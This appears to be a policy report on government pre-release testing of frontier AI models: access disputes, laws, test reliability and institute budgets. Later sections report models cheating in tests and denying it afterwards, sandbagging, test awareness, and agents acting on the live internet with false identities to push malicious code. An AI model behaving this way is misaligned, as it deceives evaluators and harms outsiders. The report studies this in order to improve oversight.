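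The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come before its public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) incorrectly describes the 30 days as a review before public release. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

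CAISI has only a supporting role in this. The order requires the lead agencies to consult the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. BGR notes that the May draft left Commerce out of that consultation. CAISI can still test models under its own agreements with developers, but the NSA decides which models are covered.

The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reported in June that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments until the order was in place. The report may be unreliable, because The Standing is a little-known site and wrongly said that CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations. CAISI had completed that many but published only a few. CAISI and AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 in July, so any ban either was temporary or did not cover Chinese models.

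The administration finished the framework at the start of August, a White House official confirmed to CBS News without describing the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Three unnamed sources told Axios that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to this arrangement, and that outsiders still didn't know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that open-weight models were exempt, but that officials had told companies they were considering including them.

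There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but the government could still publish who qualifies as a trusted partner. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Those centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money.

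Published criteria would also matter to foreign institutes. The order does not mention allied governments, and its stated reasons for early access are secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure. A foreign tester might count as a trusted partner, but Singapore and Britain cannot look up how to qualify.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that even within the United States, the order's framework could miss important models if major developers declined to take part, or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks. But developers may find it difficult to refuse. Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration showed that it could act against a company without any new licensing law.

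### From the June export ban to the October reversal

On 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government cited national security and a disputed flaw in the models' safeguards. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that Anthropic cut off all its customers rather than risk breaking the order. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 in July.

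Two weeks after Lutnick's letter, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of approved partners, according to one unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The article attributed the request to two White House offices, including the Office of the National Cyber Director. In July, CNBC's sources said companies would now need government approval for their lists of early users. A White House official replied that the government did not approve releases and that participation was voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

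Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). It has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, which went on general release, but lets approved users do cybersecurity and biology work that Fable blocks. The *Financial Times* then reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI before the launch, the first time it had left the institute out. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the same week.

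Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic's announcement restricted the model to "a set of US organisations" and that the company said it was working with the US government to widen access. The restriction doesn't fully explain why Anthropic didn't submit the model to AISI. Ticong points out that AISI had tested Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also restricted to selected American organisations after a US review.

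Another possible reason is the incident in AISI's testing that summer. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic responded by pausing some outside cyber evaluations and tightening containment, but it has not given this as its reason for withholding Mythos 5.1.

The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. The Cabinet Office said AISI was still working closely with the company and pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

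On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to the models launched that week. AISI could still use those models like any other customer, but it would have lost the chance to examine them before release.

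A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons: the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, and it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, and that Henry de Zoete, the head of AISI, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

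On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

### What is confirmed about the dispute

Documents or named people support several parts of this account, including the executive order, Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's announcement and de Zoete's acknowledgement. The request to withhold models from AISI has weaker support. Politico's sources were an unnamed senior US official and another unnamed person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Still, the request almost certainly happened, because unnamed officials from both governments confirmed it and they had different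 interests in the story.

The evidence for the reversal was thinner at first, but AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before OpenAI released it, which shows that the request was no longer stopping OpenAI. The test doesn't show whether Anthropic has gone back to its earlier practice.

The usual figure of 17 days for the length of the interruption is also approximate, because it is the time between Politico's report and the *Telegraph*'s. The White House may have made its request earlier, and Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by 1 September, 40 days before the reported reversal.

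It is harder to establish whether American officials were following an existing policy. AISI had tested Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra before the dispute became public, which seems to contradict the claim about every new model. The claim could still be true if US agencies had finished with those models first. The policy would then delay British testing without preventing it, but a delay can be almost as bad. AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. If American agencies used their full 30 days and the developer wanted to launch soon afterwards, a foreign institute would have little time to test the model.

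Analysts disagreed about how much the episode mattered. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called it "just the start of what is to come" and thought Britain would be unserious to plan on AISI keeping its access for more than two years. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, considered the episode a loss for safety because AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. Both could be right. Washington backed down quickly, but it can still make the same request again.

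### The White House accord and outside auditors

On 29 September, five days after Politico's report, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary AI commitments described in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. His AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

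If the auditors published their findings, governments in Asia and elsewhere could learn, without asking for a copy of the model, whether a developer had followed its own safety procedures. But an audit of internal controls doesn't test what a model can do, and neither does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The developers also hire the auditors. The accord gives foreign institutes no right to see a model.

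### Voluntary agreements and deals between governments

A voluntary agreement with a developer is the fastest route because it doesn't require a new law. It can also give testers things a law might not specify, such as an early checkpoint or a conversation with the engineers who built the safeguards. AISI got all of its early access through voluntary agreements. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded to the Mythos 5.1 story by arguing that an institute that relies on developers to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

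Voluntary access can be slow even for the European Union, a large market with its own AI law. The European Commission confirmed on 1 June that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September. By then, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

An agreement with the US government would address the problem AISI ran into, since the interruption came from Washington. The American and British institutes already had a deal from April 2024, but it didn't prevent the September 2026 request. IT Pro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* reported that the deal would take effect immediately and lead to similar agreements with other countries. A stronger agreement could limit how long American agencies have a model to themselves and require Washington to give written reasons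 for any longer delay.

There is a precedent for making such cooperation binding. Under a 1946 law, the United States stopped sharing nuclear research with Britain, although British scientists had helped to build the wartime bomb. Congress later relaxed the law, and in 1958 the two governments signed a binding agreement that still allows them to exchange information about nuclear weapons. The United States might accept a similar agreement on AI with one close ally, but much less probably with a body that answered to 11 governments, let alone 193.

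A treaty would also have to cover the companies, because an American promise not to interfere wouldn't oblige Anthropic to give anyone a model. Congress would have to pass a law requiring developers to cooperate with foreign testers, or each developer would have to agree to do so.

### Access as a condition of selling a model

A country can require companies to submit to testing if they want to sell there. The EU's AI Act comes closest to this. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the documents aren't enough to judge compliance or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can ask for access to the model through the developer's software interface or other technical means, including source code.

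The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. If a company refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

However, the Act doesn't give the Commission a general right to test models before release. Its duties apply to developers who put a model on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. The Commission may know that a powerful model is coming, because developers have to notify it when a model's training passes 10²⁵ calculations, or when they know that it will. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice also agree to send the AI Office a safety report before launch, but neither the notice nor the report gives the Commission access to the model.

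Under such a law, the EU could not demand access to Mythos 5.1 as a product on the European market, because Anthropic supplied it only to American organisations. If Anthropic sold Fable 5.1 in Europe, the Commission would have a better claim to the underlying model, which the two products share. But it would not have that claim before the sale, and it would probably have to argue that the claim covered a version with fewer safeguards.

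South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives its authorities less power to obtain models before release. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations must assess and reduce safety risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a representative there. When the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents and inspect the company, and it can order the company to correct a violation.

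The Korean law does not require a developer to give the country's AI safety institute a model before release. Its maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Because the fine is trivial, an American developer would comply in order to do business in South Korea or stay on good terms with its government.

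A stricter law could ban the sale of any frontier model until a public institute had tested it. A developer might then launch later in that country or not at all, and people there could still reach the model through foreign services. The United States would probably object. The EU can take these risks more easily than Malaysia can.

Requiring developers to give access could also make them less willing to cooperate voluntarily. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. Britain has so far kept its system voluntary, but Narayan told Reuters that the government would look at regulation if that system stopped protecting the public.

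### Buying power, and testing what is already public

Governments can also require testing in their contracts. A health ministry buying an AI system for its hospitals could require the supplier to give a public institute access to a version without the usual safeguards, both before the purchase and before every major update. This needs no new AI law, and a company that refused would lose only that contract.

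Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to support procurement by helping to set requirements for the firms that test AI in critical national infrastructure. Britain's accreditation service would then certify the firms that met them. This would make AISI less dependent on early access to models, but it would also go beyond AISI's present remit.

Procurement usually gives testers access before the government starts using a product, but this may be months after its public release. The ministry buying the product may also need it more than the supplier needs the sale. Several governments using the same contract terms would have more influence, and ASEAN members could agree on such terms without creating a regulator.

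The remaining option is to test only models that are already public. This works well for open-weight models, because testers can run them on their own computers for as long as they like, and the best open-weight models have recently trailed closed models by only a few months in hacking ability.

Closed models on general sale are harder to test properly. An institute that uses one as an ordinary customer gets it with its safeguards on, and the developer may close the institute's account if it repeatedly asks for help with attacks. The institute could apply to a scheme that gives cybersecurity professionals fuller access, such as Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. But the company decides whom to admit, and the US government may also influence the decision.

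### What an Asian institute or a UN body could test on its first day

From the day it opened, either body could test any model from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot whose parameters the developer had published, if it had the hardware. It could start with the AI Security Institute's free software, including Inspect and the parts of the institute's research software released in June 2026 as an "Engineering Playbook". Its testing of other models would depend on someone else's permission.

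| What it wanted to test | A shared Asian institute | A UN-linked body |
|---|---|---|
| Published open-weight models | Yes | Yes, if its mandate allowed testing |
| Closed models on general sale | Yes, with safeguards on and within the developer's terms | The same |
| AI products that governments buy | Yes, where members had put testing into their contracts | Only for products that UN agencies bought, unless members changed their own contracts |
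| Closed models with safeguards off | Only if the developer agreed | Only if the developer agreed |
| Unreleased American models | Only if the developer agreed and Washington didn't object | The same, but Washington would be more likely to object |

An Asian institute could do a lot with the access described in the first three rows. It could test whether a newly published Chinese model helped with fraud in Thai or Vietnamese, and whether a chatbot already on sale in Jakarta gave dangerous medical advice. Its members' existing contacts wouldn't automatically add much. Japan's agreement with Anthropic, for example, doesn't guarantee access to unreleased models. South Korea's science ministry might hold useful safety reports from developers, but if the country joined, the ministry would need a legal basis for passing confidential ones to a regional body.

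China's membership would not guarantee access to unreleased Chinese models either. Chinese developers would have to agree, and the Chinese government could object to sharing the models with Japanese or Indian testers, just as the US government objected to sharing American models with British testers. But Chinese firms publish many of their models, so a regional institute denied early access would usually get them weeks or months later.

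The UN's scientific panel doesn't test models, so governments would have to give a UN testing body a new mandate. A General Assembly resolution couldn't require developers to cooperate with it. The United States opposed even the panel, so it would be unlikely to encourage American companies to send unreleased models to a UN laboratory.

A standards body can do much of its work without early access. It could write rules for recording tests and try them on open-weight models, then ask AISI or another national institute to try them on a closed model. It would need early access only if it also promised to warn its members about dangerous models before their release.

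## Whether government tests are reliable enough to become standards

AISI and CAISI mostly report their results to developers and officials, who can question the testers about a score they doubt or ask what it leaves out. Once a test becomes a technical standard, people who have never spoken to the testers rely on it. A health ministry might reject a model, or a bank might install one, based on whether it passed.

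### What a standard needs from a test

A test has to measure the risk it is meant to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking task that AISI ran after staff had accidentally set it up wrongly. The error made the task impossible to solve, so a model's failure on it was not evidence about the model's skill.

Most mismatches between tests and real use are harder to spot. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that much evaluation research has concentrated on models alone. But a model that refuses to discuss drug doses in a test might discuss them freely in a clinic's app, where the developer has told it that every user is a doctor.

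Different laboratories also have to get the same result from a test. In the Network's first joint exercise, small differences in method changed the results. The AI Security Institute has since found that raising the usual limits on computing power changes how capable a model appears and how fast the best models seem to be improving. Two institutes could therefore run identical tasks with different computing limits and disagree about both a model's score and the rate of progress.

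NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in early 2026, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests as "only beginning to emerge". Evaluators also don't all disclose the same information. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), attributes this to their different roles and interests. Without details of how the tests were run, an outsider can't tell whether two scores came from the same procedure.

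The test must also be hard to game. In April 2025, Meta promoted its new Llama 4 Maverick model with a high ranking on LMArena, a public site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released to the public ranked much lower. A government standard would need a way to check that the model a developer submits is the one it releases.

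A score also can't help anyone make a decision if every strong model gets full marks. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford University's AI Index that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two models had already solved AISI's Zero Energy range when AISI first published results from it. A standard that named a particular cyber range could therefore be out of date before a committee voted on it.

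### Five models that tried to cheat

Models can game a test without help from their developers. AISI published a study of this on 21 July 2026, in which it gave models capture-the-flag tasks without prompting them to cheat. These tasks require hacking, but only within set limits. AISI counted a model as cheating if it tried to reach the goal by going outside those limits or breaking an explicit rule.

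A second language model read the full record of each run and flagged attempts to cheat. The researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against cheating they had found by hand to estimate how much it missed. Because it may have missed some attempts, AISI treats the cheating rates as minimums. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates for the five models, each of which AISI ran 475 times.

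| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat | Approximate number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

Overall, the models tried to cheat in about 11% of runs. The 6.3-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, since its 95% margin of error is about 4 points if the runs were independent. The differences among the three OpenAI models are small enough to be due to chance.

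The models' attempts to cheat included searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines that were not the target and probing the testing software for the answer. More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI concluded that the rate of cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains its models, which suggests that developers could reduce it.

AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious. They did not reliably admit it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said it was permitted, and they may have misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning was not a reliable guide either, although AISI lacked full access to it for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that frontier models are becoming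 harder to oversee.

These figures count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded, and most headlines about the study blurred that distinction. AISI's staff read the transcripts behind its published capability results, and as far as they know, no model's cheating has inflated those results. That is reassuring about AISI's past scores, but the checking slows its work and depends on skilled people having time to read. AISI says, however, that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models.

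Even if a laboratory detects every run in which a model cheats, it must decide how to count those runs in the score. In an invented example, a model does 100 runs of a set of tasks and cheats in 11 of them. It finds the hidden text in 40 of the 89 honest runs and 6 of the cheating runs. Counting every success gives a score of 46%, treating the cheating runs as failures gives 40%, and leaving them out gives 45%. Three laboratories could therefore publish different scores from the same logs without any of them making a mistake. A standard could settle this fairly easily by choosing one rule and requiring testers to report the number of cheating runs alongside the score.

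### Which way the errors point

Cheating that testers miss makes a model look more capable than it is. Other problems make it look less capable or better behaved, so testers can't rely on the errors to cancel out.

A model may detect that it is being tested. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported putting OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the history of its research. Test results could make such a model look safer than it is, because it might behave well when it detects a test or deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging.

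Testers find it difficult to tell whether a model behaves well because of its training or because it is being observed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests of one kind of misconduct, but disagreed on whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested.

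Test awareness can also make a model look worse, because a model that thinks the people in a test are imaginary may treat them worse than it would treat real people. AISI researchers examined this possibility in replicas of a test in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that wrongly decides its victims are imaginary is dangerous even if it sincerely believes this.

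Weak elicitation can only make a model look less capable than it is. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a successful test as a lower bound on capability, and adds that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another. If a standard let every laboratory choose its own testing budget, the laboratories with the smallest budgets would tend to issue the most reassuring results, and a developer that could choose its tester would have a reason to pick one of them.

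Leaked questions can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on the test. A model that has seen the answers to a biology exam looks more knowledgeable, and therefore more dangerous, than it is. But if a model has been trained to refuse the exact requests in a safeguards test, it looks safer than it is, because a criminal will word the request differently.

| Problem | Test of dangerous ability | Test of safeguards or behaviour |
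|---|---|---|
| Undetected cheating | Model looks more capable | The cheating is itself bad behaviour, so missing it makes the model look better |
| Awareness of the test | Model looks less capable if it holds back | Usually looks better, but may look worse if it thinks people are imaginary |
| Weak elicitation | Model looks less capable | Safeguards look stronger |
| Leaked questions | Model looks more capable | Safeguards look stronger |

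Most of the errors in the last column make a model look safer, so a pass on a safeguards test deserves particular suspicion. Leaks are also a problem for standards bodies, which normally publish what they write. They could follow ISED's advice on selective disclosure by publishing the rules for building and marking a test, while approved laboratories write and replace the questions in private.

### Agents that acted outside the test

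AISI's own testing went badly wrong within a week of the cheating study. It was running seven models on two cyber ranges to compare the ranges. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some of the AI agents acted on the live internet against people and organisations unconnected to the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted in its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, that in several cases people's vigilance had only narrowly prevented it.

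Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs. These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere. The runs influenced one another, because some agents found and used what an earlier one had left online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, though agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions.

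AISI acknowledged its own part in this. It had given the agents internet access and had the developers' filters switched off to find out what a capable attacker could do. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The July study had already described a model that used an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. AISI responded by strengthening its own systems, but the later agents targeted other people.

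AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and nobody was monitoring the test as it ran. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and contacted others affected. It also published a technical report, began checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour, and said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

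AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had made three changes, described in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff now control internet access more tightly and have to justify granting it. They monitor evaluations in real time so they can block any action that goes out of bounds. They have also redesigned the tests and the environments they run in, assuming that a capable model may go beyond its instructions, and they check that each task has a legitimate solution. On 1 October, about nine weeks after the incident, AISI announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped with the changes, some of which were still unfinished.

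With these changes, a model may do worse in a test than it would for a real criminal, who has the whole internet. AISI hopes to keep its tests realistic by controlling exactly what an agent can reach. Comparing results from before and after the changes still requires checking what the models could use.

### What a less experienced institute would face

AISI wasn't unusually careless for the field. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations built by one outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the partner's tests were misconfigured and gave them real access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, because that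 search had left out some transcripts. It later widened the search to about 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

Smaller evaluators have had trouble too. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research organisation's site and impersonated staff. The events took place during an evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs, and the agents did not reach any private data. AISI's report on its own mistake had been public for two months by then, but it was evidently not enough to prevent these events.

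In July 2026, AISI had a security team that spotted the traffic, engineers who could shut down the machines within an hour, and a national cybersecurity agency to call on afterwards. A new institute in Kuala Lumpur or Geneva would begin with less. Without them, it might learn of a similar incident from the victim. If the victim were in another country, the institute's host government would have to explain why a public body's software had attacked a foreign company. An institute with 11 member governments would also need to decide in advance who could order staff to stop a test.

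Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, describes what an institute would need to test AI agents securely. Before a test, staff should work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. They should give it as few permissions as possible, use passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. The guidance warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to contain the agent.

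The institute would also have to prevent unauthorised access to the models it tests. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* says that the lack of standard procedures for withdrawing access can leave evaluators with access to models long after they need it. An intruder who could use that access to alter a model's parameters might corrupt its behaviour without anyone noticing. An inexperienced institute would be an attractive target, because an unreleased model might be easier to steal from it than from the developer.

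A new institute could therefore sensibly begin with question sets, fraud and safeguards in local languages, none of which requires an agent to have open internet access. Its staff could work on dangerous cyber tests in AISI's facilities until outsiders had inspected the institute's own. A standard for those tests would need to cover the laboratory as well as the scoring. ISO/IEC 17025, the existing standard for the competence of testing laboratories, covers matters such as staff, equipment and records, but a requirement to contain an agent that tries to leave the test would be new.

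### Faults found and fixed

The best argument for the present tests is that developers act on the results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. OpenAI and Anthropic also published their own accounts in October 2025, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

According to OpenAI, CAISI's testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a customer's behalf, which together could have let an attacker take control of a customer's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws in the released version, so the case is evidence that government testers find real faults, though not always before release. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological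 misuse, some of which led to changes.

Safeguards have become harder to break. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. AISI could still bypass the safeguards of every system it tested. The improvement can't all be attributed to AISI, because developers were already working on their safeguards.

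This evidence supports red teaming more than it supports a pass mark. A tester who finds a flaw can show it to the developer, who can reproduce and repair it without anyone having to agree on what score the model deserves. A standard could likewise treat any confirmed success in eliciting a dangerous ability as proof that the model has it, but never clear a model because an attempt failed.

Testers have also agreed in some cases. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. AISI's results on Zero Energy supported OpenAI's own rating of its models, and AISI and CAISI reached a joint view of Kimi K3. But a joint report can't show that two institutes would have reached the same result separately. Several national institutes, including the American one, also use AISI's Inspect software, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, so a fault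 in Inspect could mislead all of them at once.

Several institutes could run a better check by testing the same open-weight model from the same written instructions and revealing their scores only when everyone had finished. The Network could organise this. If the scores agreed, a standards body would have much stronger grounds for adopting the instructions.

Some decisions don't need a precise score. Zorz reported that after AISI published the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. That advice would have been just as sound if GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the range in 9 runs out of 12. A law that banned any model scoring above 70% would need a far more accurate test, because a developer whose model scored just above that would have good reason to challenge the method in court.

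Other industries often rely on imperfect tests. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American group funded by car insurers, introduced a crash test in which only the front corner of a car hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 midsize luxury cars it tested earned a good or acceptable rating. Earlier tests had made cars safer even though they missed this serious weakness. Manufacturers redesigned their cars to pass the new test.

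A test of an AI model is harder to trust than a crash test, though, because the model may recognise the test and behave differently, even if its developer didn't plan this. Volkswagen designed some diesel cars to do the same. In 2015, American regulators revealed that the cars' software recognised an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. European regulators later added tests on public roads with portable equipment. An AI standard would need an equivalent, such as checks on released models and compulsory incident reports.

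## What a new body would cost, and who would trust it

A new institute could use AISI's software and published methods for free, but it would have to pay for engineers, computers and secure premises. It would also have to persuade governments that distrust one another to believe its results.

### What the existing institutes spend

Britain spends about eight times as much on its institute as the United States does. AISI is to get £240 million over the four financial years from April 2026, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). That is about $80 million a year at the October 2026 exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, where £120 million was $161 million. HM Treasury promised the institute another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) but did not say over what period.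 If the money covered the same four years, the yearly total would be about $121 million.

Congress set aside "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI for the US fiscal year that ended in September 2026 (quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*). NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) puts CAISI's funding at $11 million and requests $28 million for the following year. In November, an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), still gave the budget as $10 million.

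The Asian institutes are harder to compare because most are parts of larger organisations. In 2022 Singapore committed S$50 million, then about $36 million, to the Digital Trust Centre, two years before the centre became the safety institute. India's five-year AI programme, approved in March 2024, had a budget of about $1.25 billion, of which only about $2.5 million was to go to safety. South Korea's institute uses ETRI's staff and buildings.

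| Institute | Money | People |
|---|---|---|
| **AISI** | About $80 million a year from April 2026, plus $161 million promised in October 2026 | Over 100 technical staff (July 2026); about 200 in all (December 2025) |
| **CAISI** | $10–11 million (fiscal 2026); $28 million requested for fiscal 2027 | About 60, by J-AISI's count (early 2026) |
| **J-AISI** | Spread across IPA and partner bodies | About 30, including part-timers (March 2026) |
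| **Singapore** | About $36 million for the whole Digital Trust Centre (2022) | Part of a university centre |
| **India** | About $2.5 million over five years for safe and trusted AI (2024) | Mostly staff of partner institutions |

In 2025 AISI advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 ($87,000 to $195,000), including an allowance on top of normal civil service pay. The top of that range was close to the pay ceiling for most American federal staff. Large developers pay senior researchers several times as much, so a new institute would have to attract people who care about the work or want a few years of government experience.

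AISI also has an advantage in computing. Britain promised it priority access to the national research computers, which now include Isambard-AI in Bristol. DSIT has committed £1 billion ($1.3 billion) to expanding that national resource twentyfold. CAISI has less money but can build tests with other federal agencies. India offers its researchers more than 30,000 subsidised AI processors, which a regional institute might be able to use if India were a member.

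### A rough budget for a regional team

This example assumes that a group of Asian countries wants 25 people to test 20 models a year for fraud, weak safeguards in ten languages, and simpler hacking skills. They would leave tests involving biological weapons and the hardest cyber ranges to AISI. The figures below are assumptions in 2026 dollars, and the staff costs include taxes and pensions.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
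|---|---|---|
| Engineers and researchers | 12 at $180,000 | $2.16 million |
| Security and computing staff | 4 at $160,000 | $0.64 million |
| Fraud and language specialists, lawyers, administrators | 9 at $80,000 | $0.72 million |
| Native speakers to mark answers | 8,000 hours at $20 | $0.16 million |
| Rented processors for open-weight models | 32 at $3 an hour, all year | $0.84 million |
| Long agent tests | 100 runs per model at $85 | $0.17 million |
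| Secure offices, equipment and travel | Lump sum | $1.20 million |
| Contractors for new tests and security checks | Lump sum | $1.00 million |
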